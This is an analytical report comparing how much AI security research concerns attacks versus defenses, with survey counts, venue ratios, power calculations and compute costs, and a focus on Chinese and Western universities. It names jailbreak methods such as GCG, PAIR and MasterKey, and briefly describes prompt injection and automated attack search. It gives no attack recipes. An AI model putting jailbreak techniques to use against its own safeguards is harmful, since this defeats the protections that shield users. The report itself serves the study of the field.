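Whether the missing papers are mostly attacks depends on what these laboratories study. The surveys that Zhang sorted suggest that a laboratory working on evading face recognition or inferring private training data, in China or elsewhere, would very likely publish mostly attacks, while one working on proofs that models resist attacks would publish mostly defenses. Finding out how common each kind is in China would require labeling the full 2025 and 2026 publication lists of security groups at universities such as Zhejiang and Huazhong, including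 their papers on smaller models.

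## How attack-heavy the field is as a whole

A high attack share in China would be unusual only if the worldwide share were lower. The most useful worldwide baseline comes from Zhang, who collected the figures for a position paper arguing that AI security research should reward defense more. Zhang also published the dataset, so readers who suspect that this argument influenced the count can check the labels. The dataset contains somewhat more attacks than defenses overall, but the balance varies enormously by subject.

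### Papers cited in 16 systematization papers

Zhang's main sample comes from the bibliographies of 16 systematization papers on AI security and privacy, published between 2018 and 2025, mostly at leading security conferences. Without duplicates, it contains 644 attack papers (55%) and 518 defense papers. Zhang writes that 11 of the 16 bibliographies contain more attacks than defenses. The figures in the appendix give 12, but two of those are nearly even, at 30 to 26 and 28 to 26.

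With duplicates included, the bibliographies list 787 attacks and 563 defenses, a ratio of 1.40. Removing duplicates cut the attacks by 18% but the defenses by only 8%, so attack papers appear in several bibliographies more often than defense papers do. This is partly because some surveys overlap in topic. For example, two cover the recovery of private data from federated learning, in which many devices train a model together without pooling their data. Surveys on many subjects probably also cite the same famous attacks. Someone who reads several surveys could then overestimate how many attacks there are.

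The subject of a survey matters far more than duplicates do.

| Systematization papers | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five most attack-heavy, each on one kind of attack | 378 | 48 | 7.9 | 89% |
| Three on kinds of defense | 54 | 251 | 0.22 | 18% |
| The other eight | 355 | 264 | 1.34 | 57% |
| All 16 | 787 | 563 | 1.40 | 58% |
| All 16, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 | 55% |

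The five most attack-heavy papers include the surveys on inferring private training data and evading facial recognition. The three papers on defenses cover proofs that a model resists attack, statistical models that protect privacy, and guardrails against jailbreaks. Zhang observes that surveys that lean toward defense usually do so because their subject is a defensive method, not because broad surveys of threats give defenses equal space.

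The overall ratio therefore depends on which surveys happen to exist. With duplicates left in, it would be 1.92 without the survey on proofs, 1.10 without the survey on attacking models whose internals are hidden, and 1.51 without either. The 57% for the other eight surveys may be the fairest single figure for AI security, although several of those are also about one kind of attack.

### Papers cited in other surveys

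Zhang then added more surveys, 21 according to the text but 24 according to the appendix. Of the 24, 21 have a count of attacks, 19 have a count of defenses, and 16 have both. For these surveys Zhang counted only the papers that matched each survey's topic and did not remove duplicates, so the results are not strictly comparable with the first sample.

Zhang computed an attack-to-defense ratio for 15 of the surveys, and the mean is 2.15. Pooled, the same 15 surveys contain 627 attacks and 374 defenses, which is a ratio of 1.68 and an attack share of 63%. The mean is higher largely because three surveys with fewer than ten defenses each have ratios of 5.13, 3.57 and 3.33. Those three contain about 11% of the papers (86 attacks and 21 defenses) but account for 37% of the sum of the ratios. The median, which is hardly affected by such extremes, is 1.81.

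The sixteenth survey with both counts, on unlearning, covers 14 attacks and 68 defenses. Zhang gives no ratio for it. Including it would lower the pooled ratio to 1.45 and the mean to 2.03. Arguably it should be left out because much unlearning research has little to do with attackers, but the same is true of some papers in the other surveys.

Four of the 15 surveys are about language models, the subject on which people most often form an impression of Chinese research. Together they list 156 attacks and 86 defenses, a ratio of 1.81, with attacks making up 64% of the total. Some papers probably appear in more than one of the four. The ratio also varies a surprising amount between surveys. Two of them, both from 2026, review attacks and defenses in jailbreaking, but the one by Hakim and colleagues has 41 attacks and 8 defenses (a ratio of 5.13), while the one by Knowlton and colleagues has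 25 attacks and 31 defenses (0.81). Adding the systematization paper on jailbreak guardrails to the four surveys would lower their pooled ratio to 1.33. Attacks seem to outnumber defenses in research on language models, but it is unclear by how much.

### Security conferences and AI conferences

Zhang also recorded where each paper in the first sample appeared. Security venues published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defenses, and AI venues published 332 attacks and 297 defenses. The remaining 123 attacks and 131 defenses were preprints or papers in other venues, so the whole excess of attacks comes from peer-reviewed security and AI venues.

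| Venue | Ratio | Attack share |
|---|---|---|
| **All security venues** | 2.10 | 68% |
| USENIX Security | 3.50 | 78% |
| IEEE S&P | 3.00 | 75% |
| NDSS | 2.33 | 70% |
| ACM CCS | 1.95 | 66% |
| **All AI venues** | 1.12 | 53% |
| ECCV (computer vision) | 17.00 | 94% |
| ICCV (computer vision) | 10.00 | 91% |
| CVPR (computer vision) | 4.64 | 82% |
| ICLR | 0.95 | 49% |
| ICML | 0.84 | 46% |
| NeurIPS | 0.82 | 45% |
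| AAAI | 0.71 | 42% |

All four large security conferences published more attacks than defenses, and Zhang infers that security research in general favors attacks, not just the reviewers of one conference. The four general AI conferences at the bottom of the table all published more defenses than attacks. Computer vision is the exception within AI, which Zhang attributes to research on adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model. These attacks became a standard way to show how brittle a model was, while defenses often failed to earn lasting trust. The two highest ratios may also reflect small numbers of papers, since 17 attacks and one defense would give a ratio of 17.

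These venue figures come from the same 16 bibliographies, so the choice of surveys affects them too. The survey on proofs supplies 162 defenses, and researchers publish much of that mathematical work at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. The survey on models with hidden internals supplies 172 attacks, many of which probably involve images and appeared at vision conferences. These two surveys may account for some of the contrast between general AI conferences and vision conferences. The lead for attacks at security conferences is harder to explain this way, because it appears at all four and neither survey is mainly about security-conference work. If that lead is real, a country whose researchers publish mostly at security conferences will look attack-heavy for that reason alone.

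Counting the attack and defense papers published at security conferences would settle how attack-heavy the field is. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, reviewed all 1,549 papers that the four large conferences accepted from 2019 to 2021 and found 88 on adversarial machine learning, or about 6%. Two people could label those 88 as attacks or defenses in a few days.

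### The trend since 2016

Up to about 2015, Zhang's sample contains few attack or defense papers, in similar numbers. Attack papers outnumber defense papers from around 2016 onward. The gap is wider from 2017 to 2022 and largest in 2021.

Zhang uses this trend to argue against the idea that a young field needs to map its threats before it can defend against them. If attacks outnumbered defenses only because the field was young, Zhang argues, the gap should have shrunk as the field matured. But Zhang measures the gap in number of papers, and a gap measured that way tends to grow with the field. If researchers published 10 attacks and 8 defenses in one year and 100 attacks and 80 defenses some years later, the gap would grow from 2 papers to 20 while the ratio stayed at 1.25. Yearly ratios would be a better test, and they could have been falling while the gap widened.

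After 2022, both numbers fall and the gap narrows. Zhang warns against reading this as a real decline or as a sign that defenses are catching up, since surveys miss most of the newest papers. Most jailbreak research came after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, so it falls in the period for which Zhang's yearly figures are least reliable.

### Newer collections

*Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025) covers that period much better. The team, led from Fudan University in Shanghai with co-authors on several continents, searched for papers by type of model and type of threat and kept 390 technical ones, 346 of them from 2023 and 2024. They report that 60% are on attacks and 40% on defenses, a ratio of 1.5, and call for more attention to defense. Their complaint about the whole field is much the same as the one foreigners make about China.

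The survey's outline lists 232 attacks and 160 defenses, close to the reported split. The defenses include 14 papers on alignment training and 23 on protecting intellectual property, such as stopping an image generator from imitating an artist's work. Without these two groups, there would be 1.89 attacks per defense. For language models alone, the outline lists 86 attacks and 48 defenses, a ratio of 1.79, which is almost the same as the 1.81 from Zhang's four surveys. Excluding alignment training leaves 34 defenses and raises the ratio to 2.53.

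Even in jailbreak research, the balance between attacks and defenses depends on the kind of model. Ma and colleagues list 25 jailbreak attacks and 12 defenses for language models, but 12 attacks and 25 defenses for image generators. Most of those 25 defenses make a model unable to depict a particular thing. Erasing a concept in this way may attract many papers because it is a clear task that researchers can attempt in many ways.

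Research on AI agents, which use tools and take actions on a user's behalf, looks more balanced. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 128 papers and other documents from 2023 to October 2025 and found 51 attack methods and 60 defense methods. The selection may have favored defenses, because it excluded work on models that are not part of an agent, which removes most jailbreak papers. The search terms also included "isolation" and "access control", which are names of protections. Still, defenses may be easier to propose for agents, because a designer can limit what the software around a model is allowed to do without fixing the model.

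Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, counted 58 attacks and 61 defenses for robots and similar machines that run on large models. This near balance depends on how widely they searched. Their core papers, which deal directly with such models controlling a machine, include 50 attacks and 36 defenses, a ratio of 1.39. Another 22 defenses, but only three attacks, come from neighboring subjects such as autonomous driving or use methods that could carry over to robots. Some of the defenses are also meant to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a robot failing to pick something up, rather than attacks.

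| Collection | Attacks | Defenses | Ratio | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, 16 systematization papers | 644 | 518 | 1.24 | 55% |
| Zhang, 15 other surveys | 627 | 374 | 1.68 | 63% |
| Zhang, the four of these on language models | 156 | 86 | 1.81 | 64% |
| Ma and colleagues, large models of all kinds | 232 | 160 | 1.45 | 59% |
| Kim and colleagues, AI agents | 51 | 60 | 0.85 | 46% |
| Liu and colleagues, robots | 58 | 61 | 0.95 | 49% |

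The yearly figures for robots don't support reading the last two rows as a sign that newer subjects lean toward defense or that the field is becoming less attack-heavy. Liu and colleagues found 21 attacks and 27 defenses from 2025, but 30 attacks and 23 defenses from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

Equal totals can also hide gaps in protection. In the robot papers, 29 attacks and 46 defenses involve the step that turns a model's output into an action, while 15 attacks and 8 defenses involve users' instructions. Researchers have apparently concentrated on stopping a bad action at the last moment. That is sensible if nobody fully trusts the model, but it does little to detect tampering with the robot's memory or beliefs. Liu and colleagues add that the number of papers on a weakness measures how much attention researchers give it, not how likely anyone is to exploit it.

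### What the baseline leaves out

Each of these collections includes only papers that someone selected, which can be a small share of the literature. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), an audit of attacks on language models, reports that surveys relying on manual review cover only 50 to 150 papers each, while the number of papers on language-model security has reached five digits. Zhang's four language-model surveys contain at most 242 distinct papers on attacks and defenses, which is less than 3% of the literature even if it totals only 10,000 papers.

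Surveyors select papers for relevance and quality rather than at random, which is a bigger problem than the small size of their samples. Moia and colleagues started with 2,217 search results and ended with 198 papers. They dropped 106 because, in their subjective judgment, the papers lacked substantial discussion. This kind of selection makes the literature look more balanced than it is if weak attack papers are more common than weak defense papers, and less balanced if the reverse is true. Moia and colleagues give no separate totals for attacks and defenses, so their collection can't serve as another check on the ratio.

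The number of attack papers also overstates how many different attacks there are. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* reports that researchers repeatedly rediscover attacks with slight variations, and that one well-known jailbreak method appears under 29 names across 376 papers.

Zhang's figures mostly leave out alignment, governance and some other parts of AI safety. Zhang acknowledges this and suggests a larger count using DBLP, a public index of computer science papers, with software to sort the papers by topic. The current baseline describes research on deliberate attacks and defenses against them, so it is a poor standard for judging a collection like Concordia AI's, which includes many alignment papers.

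Zhang recorded a label, a year and a venue for each paper in the main sample, but not where its authors worked. The 644 attacks and 518 defenses include Chinese papers, but the published figures don't show how many. If Chinese groups wrote a large part of the literature and favored attacks, they would have raised the worldwide share of attacks, and comparing them with that share would understate the difference between them and other groups. The dataset lists the individual papers, though, so someone could look up their authors' universities and calculate separate ratios for China and the West.

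## Chinese and Western output compared

No published table appears to count attack and defense papers by country. Zhang labeled papers as attacks or defenses but did not record where their authors worked. Chu and colleagues recorded geography only for the 31 safety benchmarks they studied, and only by continent. They also combined Asia with Oceania, so a benchmark from Melbourne would be grouped with one from Beijing. The large databases of AI research record authors' countries but do not separate attacks from defenses. Until someone combines these sources, any claim about whether Chinese universities are more attack-heavy than Western ones rests on impression.

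### What the country figures cover

The fullest country figures come from *AI safety*, a research data page from the Emerging Technology Observatory, which is a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The page counts English-language articles with at least one author in each country.

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period | Citations per article |
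|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% | 48.1 |
| China | 6,772 | 365% | 35.5 |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% | 32.3 |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% | 37.8 |
| Canada | 1,486 | 137% | 39.8 |
| Australia | 1,186 | 177% | 50.9 |

These figures include companies as well as universities, and safety is defined very broadly. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that a machine learning model selects any article related to AI safety or security and sometimes includes irrelevant ones. Articles published only in Chinese are missing.

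The United States has about 1.75 times as many safety articles as China. These totals don't show the balance between attacks and defenses, but they do show that the common impression can't be true of the number of attacks unless the two countries differ greatly in emphasis. For China to have published more attacks than the United States, the share of attacks among its safety articles would have to be more than 1.75 times as high, for example over 35% against 20%. A much smaller difference would make a Chinese safety paper somewhat more likely than an American one to be an attack.

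China also has few safety papers for the size of its AI research. It appeared on roughly twice as many AI papers as the United States in 2025, according to Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers*. But safety made up only 1% of Chinese AI papers from 2017 to 2021, compared with 5% of American ones, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*. The small number of defenses from China may therefore reflect a shortage of safety research of every kind.

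A fair comparison of the two countries' attack shares would match papers by year, because Chinese output has grown faster. China published about 4.7 times as many safety articles in 2024 as in 2019, while the United States published about 1.7 times as many. The Chinese papers are therefore newer on average, and a larger share of them dates from after ChatGPT's release. If the attack share of the whole field changed over that time, the two countries' pooled shares would differ even if their shares had been identical in every year.

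*Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) gives more detail on what each country works on. From 168,331 papers published at 77 leading computer science conferences between 2019 and 2024, Xia, Zhu and colleagues used a language model to pick out those about language models, then used software to group them into 50 topics. The United States ranked first and China second throughout, and Britain was usually third. Hong Kong, counted separately, had climbed to fourth by 2024.

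All three countries worked on adapting models efficiently, improving their reasoning and reducing false statements. The United States focused more on applications and prompting, China on models that combine images and text, and Britain on embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers. Xia and colleagues mention neither attacks nor defenses when describing these specialties.

This is only weak evidence that the countries are alike. With 50 topics, the average topic has 324 papers, so a smaller specialty could easily have been grouped into a larger topic. The software also grouped papers by how similar their abstracts were, and an abstract about a new jailbreak reads much like one about stopping it, so even a topic devoted to jailbreaks would probably have mixed attacks with defenses.

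CSET's Map of Science, which groups related papers into clusters, provides weak, mixed evidence on whether Chinese groups favor attacks. An informal search found eight AI safety clusters in which more than 10% of the papers were Chinese. Three of these were about adversarial robustness and backdoors, where attack research is common. But the cluster on prompt injection, an attack in which planted text misdirects a model, was one of 11 with a Chinese share below 10%. About 12% of all safety articles have a Chinese author, so a cluster just under the 10% cutoff would be close to normal. The robustness clusters also include research on defenses.

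### Well-known Western attacks

Western universities contributed to early research on jailbreak attacks. In July 2023, Carnegie Mellon researchers introduced GCG, one of the best-known automated attacks, in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). *Jailbroken* (2023), released the same month and funded in part by Berkeley AI Research, examined why safety training fails and presented two more attacks that later researchers often test. In October, a University of Pennsylvania group introduced PAIR, which uses one language model to attack another, in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023).

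The Pennsylvania group worked on defense as well as attacks. Also in October 2023, four of PAIR's six authors released SmoothLLM, a defense against jailbreaks.

### A count of 25 jailbreak methods

Famous papers are a poor sample because whoever selects them can choose papers that support a particular answer. A list that other people compiled for another purpose is somewhat better. Chu, Liu and colleagues at CISPA, a German research center, tested 17 attacks and eight defenses in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (2024). They published a later version at a language-processing conference as *JailbreakRadar* (2025). They were comparing how well the methods work, so they had no obvious reason to favor any country. Attacks make up 68% of their list, or 2.1 attacks per defense.

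At least eight of the 25 methods did not come from universities. Three of the attacks are from a public website where people shared jailbreaks. Five of the defenses are company tools: a moderation system from OpenAI and four filters from Meta. This leaves 14 attacks and three defenses that could be university work.

The table below includes a method only if an affiliation or a funding acknowledgment ties it to a university in the country or region concerned.

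| | Attacks | Defenses |
|---|---|---|
| At least one mainland Chinese university | 1 | 0 |
| At least one Western university | 6 | 0 |

The Western attacks are GCG, PAIR, the two from *Jailbroken*, *COLD-Attack* (2024), which the US National Science Foundation supported, and *MasterKey* (2023). *MasterKey* is also the only Chinese entry. It counts as both because its Singapore-led team included authors at mainland Chinese and Western universities.

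Eight attacks and three defenses remain unassigned. One of the attacks, *GPTFUZZER* (2023), acknowledges support from the Chinese company Ant Group, but that alone doesn't make it Chinese university output.

The Chinese attack share could range from 25% to 100%, depending on the missing labels. It would be 25% if all three unassigned defenses had a mainland university among their affiliations and none of the unassigned attacks did, and 100% if none of the defenses did. The Western share is less sensitive. It would still be 67% (six attacks and three defenses) if all three unassigned defenses were Western and none of the eight unassigned attacks were. Someone who knew the field only from this list would conclude that Western universities mostly publish attacks and leave defense to companies, which is much the same as the common impression of Chinese universities.

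The list doesn't justify that conclusion, because it was not meant to represent what universities publish. Its compilers tested only external defenses, which work around a finished model, and left out every method that makes the model itself more resistant. The list is also too short. Even if every label were filled in and the 25 methods were split evenly between China and the West, the two attack shares would have to differ by about 37 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

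The mix of attacks and defenses in a benchmark also depends heavily on who compiles it. In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) assembled a much larger set of defenses for a jailbreak benchmark. They work at the AI institute of the state-owned company China Telecom, some jointly with Chinese universities. They also describe two earlier toolkits, AISafetyLab and PandaGuard, that include both attacks and defenses.

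| Collection | Attacks | Defenses | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *JailbreakRadar* | 17 | 8 | 68% |
| PandaGuard | 19 | 12 | 61% |
| AISafetyLab | 13 | 16 | 45% |
| Chen and colleagues | 19 | 29 | 40% |

All four teams drew on the same worldwide literature. The German and China Telecom lists share many attacks, including GCG and PAIR. But Chen and colleagues also included defenses that retrain or edit the model, along with SmoothLLM, the Pennsylvania group's defense. They added two attacks with mainland university authors that the German list lacks, DeepInception and CipherChat. The attack shares at the top and bottom of the table are 28 points apart, which reflects what each team wanted to test rather than a difference between German and Chinese research.

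### How many papers a comparison needs

Suppose that Chinese universities really publish 2.0 attacks per defense and Western universities 1.5. Their attack shares would be 67% and 60%. In two small samples of papers, chance could easily hide this gap or reverse it. The usual standard is to collect enough papers for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (this is called 80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of finding one where none exists. If the two shares are p₁ and p₂, the number of papers needed on each side is approximately

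n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. For shares of 67% and 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.462 / 0.00444, or about 815 papers per side. The total of 1,630 attack and defense papers is more than the 1,162 that Zhang collected worldwide.

Larger differences are much easier to detect, because the required number falls with the square of the gap.

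| Attack-to-defense ratios | Attack shares | Papers needed per side |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 and 1.5 | 67% and 60% | about 815 |
| 2.0 and 1.0 | 67% and 50% | about 135 |
| 4.0 and 1.5 | 80% and 60% | about 80 |
| 4.0 and 1.0 | 80% and 50% | about 35 |

The last row is probably closest to what people mean when they say that Chinese groups publish many attacks and few defenses while Western groups publish similar numbers of each. About 70 randomly chosen papers would be enough to test this strong version of the claim. If the Chinese and Western shares came out close together, a difference that large would be hard to believe, although a modest one could still exist.

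These numbers count only attacks and defenses, so a researcher would have to sort through many more papers to reach them. Only five of the 16 Chinese university papers that Concordia AI highlighted in 2024 counted as attacks or defenses under the strictest rule. At that rate, finding 815 would require sorting about 2,600 papers, which Concordia AI would take nearly five years to collect at its recent pace. A study of the smaller difference would therefore have to draw on security and machine learning conferences, where attacks and defenses are more common.

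Labeling errors would further increase the number of papers needed. If the people sorting the papers mistook 10% of attacks for defenses and 10% of defenses for attacks, true shares of 67% and 60% would appear as 63% and 58%. Detecting that narrower gap would take about 1,310 papers per side. The formula also assumes that papers are independent, but a laboratory that publishes one attack will often publish a follow-up, so 815 papers from ten laboratories would be less informative than 815 from a hundred. Joint Chinese and Western papers also break the assumption because they belong to both samples. The simplest solution would be to leave them out of the test and report them separately.

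The quickest available test is to add affiliations to Zhang's dataset. If this produced 300 papers from Chinese universities and 600 from Western ones, the comparison would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 10 points, such as 65% against 55%. It could not reliably distinguish a ratio of 2.0 from one of 1.5. The dataset is also weak on recent work, which is a serious drawback for studying China, where output has grown so fast.

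### How venues could create a difference

Even a large, careful count could find a difference between Chinese and Western output that comes only from where researchers publish. In Zhang's sample, attacks make up 67.7% of the attack and defense papers in security venues and 52.8% of those in AI venues. If two countries both matched these shares, the one that published a larger proportion of its papers in security venues would have a higher overall share of attacks.

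| Papers in security venues | Papers in AI venues | Overall attack share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 61.7% | 1.61 |
| 20% | 80% | 55.8% | 1.26 |

The first country's share is 0.6 × 67.7% + 0.4 × 52.8%, or 61.7%, and the second country's is calculated the same way. The two shares differ by 6 points, nearly as much as the gap between ratios of 2.0 and 1.5. A study with 815 papers per side that ignored venues could easily report this as a national difference.

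A country that published only in security venues would have a ratio of 2.10, and one that published only in AI venues would have a ratio of 1.12. Their shares would differ by 15 points, which is the most that the split between security and AI venues can explain. If Chinese and Western shares differed by 25 points, the split could not be the whole reason.

Computer vision may have a bigger effect. In Zhang's sample, the vision conference CVPR has 4.64 attacks per defense, while the general conference NeurIPS has 0.82. Chinese researchers focus on vision more than American researchers do, while Americans have a slight lead in language processing, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI research*. Xia and colleagues also found a Chinese emphasis on models that combine images and text, which fits this pattern.

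Suppose one country publishes 40% of its attack and defense papers at CVPR and another publishes 10% there, with the rest of both countries' papers at NeurIPS. The first country would have an attack-to-defense ratio of 1.50 and the second 0.95, even though both had the same ratio at each conference. These percentages are invented, and nobody seems to have published the real figures for attack and defense papers. But if Chinese safety researchers share their country's general preference for computer vision, this would raise China's share of attack papers.

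Comparing papers only within venues could overcorrect for this. A group that wants to publish attacks may choose a security conference because reviewers there seem to like them, and the comparison would then hide part of the difference it was supposed to measure. It is probably better to hold the researchers' field constant, since most researchers enter a field long before they choose where to send a particular paper. That would mean comparing Chinese security laboratories with Western ones, and doing the same for vision laboratories. It would also take more papers, about 815 per side in security and another 815 per side in vision, to tell a ratio of 2.0 from 1.5 separately in each field.

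## Whether attacks are cheaper to research than defenses

One explanation for a Chinese lean toward attacks is a shortage of compute, or computing power. On this account, a student can break a model from a laptop but has to retrain one to make it safer, and Chinese universities lack the machines for retraining. The argument has three premises:

1. Attack papers need less compute than defense papers.
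2. Chinese universities have less compute than Western ones.
3. Research groups that are short of compute choose cheaper topics.

The argument fails if any of them is false, and a small difference at each step would explain very little.

Researchers often measure compute in GPU-hours. A GPU is the type of processor that runs most AI models, and a GPU-hour is one GPU used for an hour. Most published figures are for Nvidia's A100 or its faster successors, the H100 and H200.

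### The cost of attacks

The cheapest attacks only send queries to a model through a company's paid interface. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) compares methods by how many queries they need for each successful jailbreak. The paper's new method averages 7.9, and PAIR, the attack from the University of Pennsylvania, averages 35.3. *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists the price of one Alibaba model as $1.60 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $6.40 per million output tokens. If a typical query has 500 tokens and the reply has 2,000, each exchange costs about 1.4 cents, so 200 successful jailbreaks would cost about $21 with the new method and $96 with PAIR. A real project also has to pay for failed ideas and for tests on several models, but a small grant would cover the total.

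Attacks that search with gradients, which measure how a small change to the input would affect the output, need GPUs and access to the model's parameters. *Sockpuppetting* (2026) reports using about 450 GPU-hours on A100s for its main experiments, which attacked three small open-weight models. In *Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026), experiments with an existing attack on 100 pairs of prompts took 18 to 50 hours on one A100, depending on the model.

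Research takes much more compute when it tests many combinations. *SoundBreak* (2026), on audio attacks, used about 2,500 GPU-hours. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025), a study of attack success rates, used about 4,605, including 1,831 to try 100 variations of each of 520 prompts. The example needing the most compute is *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* (2026), which has a test set of 11,279 queries. Reproducing it would require running 980 combinations of jailbreak and model for up to 110 hours each, or roughly 107,000 GPU-hours.

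### The cost of defenses

Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, is a common way to build a defense and often takes little compute. In *BarrierSteer* (2026), two established defenses of this kind took less than an hour to train per model, while checking that the model could still do ordinary tasks took one to three hours. Safety training based on ratings of the model's answers took longer, at 232 to 240 GPU-hours per cycle in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025).

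The cost of training a guardrail varies more. For *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), a filter for images, each training run took 2 to 7 GPU-hours. The largest model in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which checks both images and text, took about 44 hours on eight H200s, or about 352 GPU-hours. Studying filters can cost much less. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares two ways of training a classifier to recognize unsafe prompts, and the whole study cost $88.60 on rented gaming cards.

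Some defenses need no training, and some need no GPU. The simplest is a safety instruction added to every request. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) examines jailbreak detectors that run on ordinary processors.

Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *AdvChain*, showed that a good defense can require little data. They worked on models that reason in steps before answering, where a small early mistake can grow into a harmful answer or a needless refusal. They fine-tuned the models on 1,000 examples of reasoning that goes wrong and then recovers. In 800 of these the reasoning starts toward a harmful answer, and in the other 200 it starts toward refusing a harmless request. The result was about as robust as a model trained on 15 times more data. They ran all the experiments on eight RTX 4090 gaming cards. The first and last authors work at the Shenzhen campus of the Chinese University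 of Hong Kong, so this is a cheap defense from a mainland university.

The most expensive defenses involve pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and then trained models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach them the missing material. Each training run took about 15,600 hours of H100 GPU time (about 3.14 × 10²² operations at about 5.58 × 10¹⁴ per second). The compute contract for all the runs was worth $476,000.

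The filtering added less than 1% to the compute for a training run. A company that is going to pretrain a model anyway pays only for the filter, but academics who want to show that filtering works have to pay for the whole model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering is also harder on the very large datasets behind leading models, because of high costs and filtering errors.

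### An attack paper and a defense paper priced

*$100K or 100 Days* (2024) gives a price of about $650,000 for reserving eight A100s from Amazon for five years, or $1.85 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the 450 GPU-hours used for *Sockpuppetting* would cost about $830. One pretraining run by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $29,000, or 35 times as much. This is probably an underestimate, because the run used H100s, which are more expensive to rent.

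Few defense papers involve pretraining, though, so a fairer comparison would use fine-tuning. Suppose a group compares five defenses on four models, with three training runs for each pairing. At the top of the ranges in *BarrierSteer*, training and testing take about 5.7 hours on two GPUs for each of the 60 runs. The total is about 690 GPU-hours, or $1,280, roughly one and a half times the cost of the attack paper.

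The table prices every GPU-hour at $1.85 and ignores differences in speed between GPUs.

| Source | Work | GPU-hours | Time on four GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | Defense, one training cycle | 240 | 2.5 days | $440 |
| *SafeAtlas-VL* | Defense, training one guardrail | 352 | 3.7 days | $650 |
| *Sockpuppetting* | Attack, main experiments | 450 | 4.7 days | $830 |
| Invented example | Defense, comparison of five methods | 690 | 7.2 days | $1,280 |
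| *SoundBreak* | Attack, all experiments | 2,500 | 26 days | $4,600 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Defense, one pretraining run | 15,632 | 163 days | $29,000 |
| *Jailbreaking for the Average Jane* | Attack, full reproduction | 107,000 | 3 years | $198,000 |

The first two rows understate the cost of defenses because they cover a single training run and leave out testing and failed attempts. Even so, the costs of attacks and defenses overlap a great deal. Attacks through a paid interface are cheaper than almost anything else, and most universities can't afford pretraining, but many attacks and defenses would each take a group with four GPUs a week or less.

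A larger sample suggests the same. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models. Accepted papers used a median of four GPUs, though only about one paper in six stated how many it used. Security papers used somewhat fewer than papers in other areas, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among the stages of model development, only pretraining used significantly more. The security category includes both attacks and defenses, so the data can't show which of the two needs fewer GPUs.

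Zhang makes a better case that defenses take a lot of resources, for reasons that have little to do with GPU-hours. Researchers can extract a neural network from a chip by using fairly accessible laboratory equipment to measure physical signals such as power use. Preventing this may require redesigning the chip. Some software defenses are simple in principle but must be tuned carefully for each product to avoid making the model less useful. Zhang thinks academics are well placed to show that a system can be attacked but poorly placed to build and maintain its defenses. This would push universities toward attack research, in the West as much as in China.

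AI agents can also now search for new attack methods automatically, as *Claudini* (2026) demonstrated, which lowers the cost of attack research everywhere.

### Academic compute in China and the West

Western academics don't have much compute. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey from *$100K or 100 Days*, in which the typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. The survey had only 50 respondents, from 35 institutions in various countries. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only four gaming graphics cards in a desktop computer.

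Shared public computing helps, but unevenly. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Allen and Taufer report that researchers at the most research-intensive universities used roughly three quarters of the computing time across US national computing resources from 2014 to 2023. German universities and colleges have 87 computing clusters, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Fourteen rank among the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, but only five of those are built mainly around GPUs. *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025) gives an average of 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users.

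No comparable count seems to exist for Chinese universities. Packer and Huang (2025), in *Can China's universities power it to victory in the global AI race?*, quote a professor in Ningbo who says nearly all Chinese universities have seen heavy investment in AI. They also report that many top universities have expanded enrollment faster than research funding or laboratory infrastructure. Some universities partner with companies such as Huawei and Alibaba, which may bring in extra resources.

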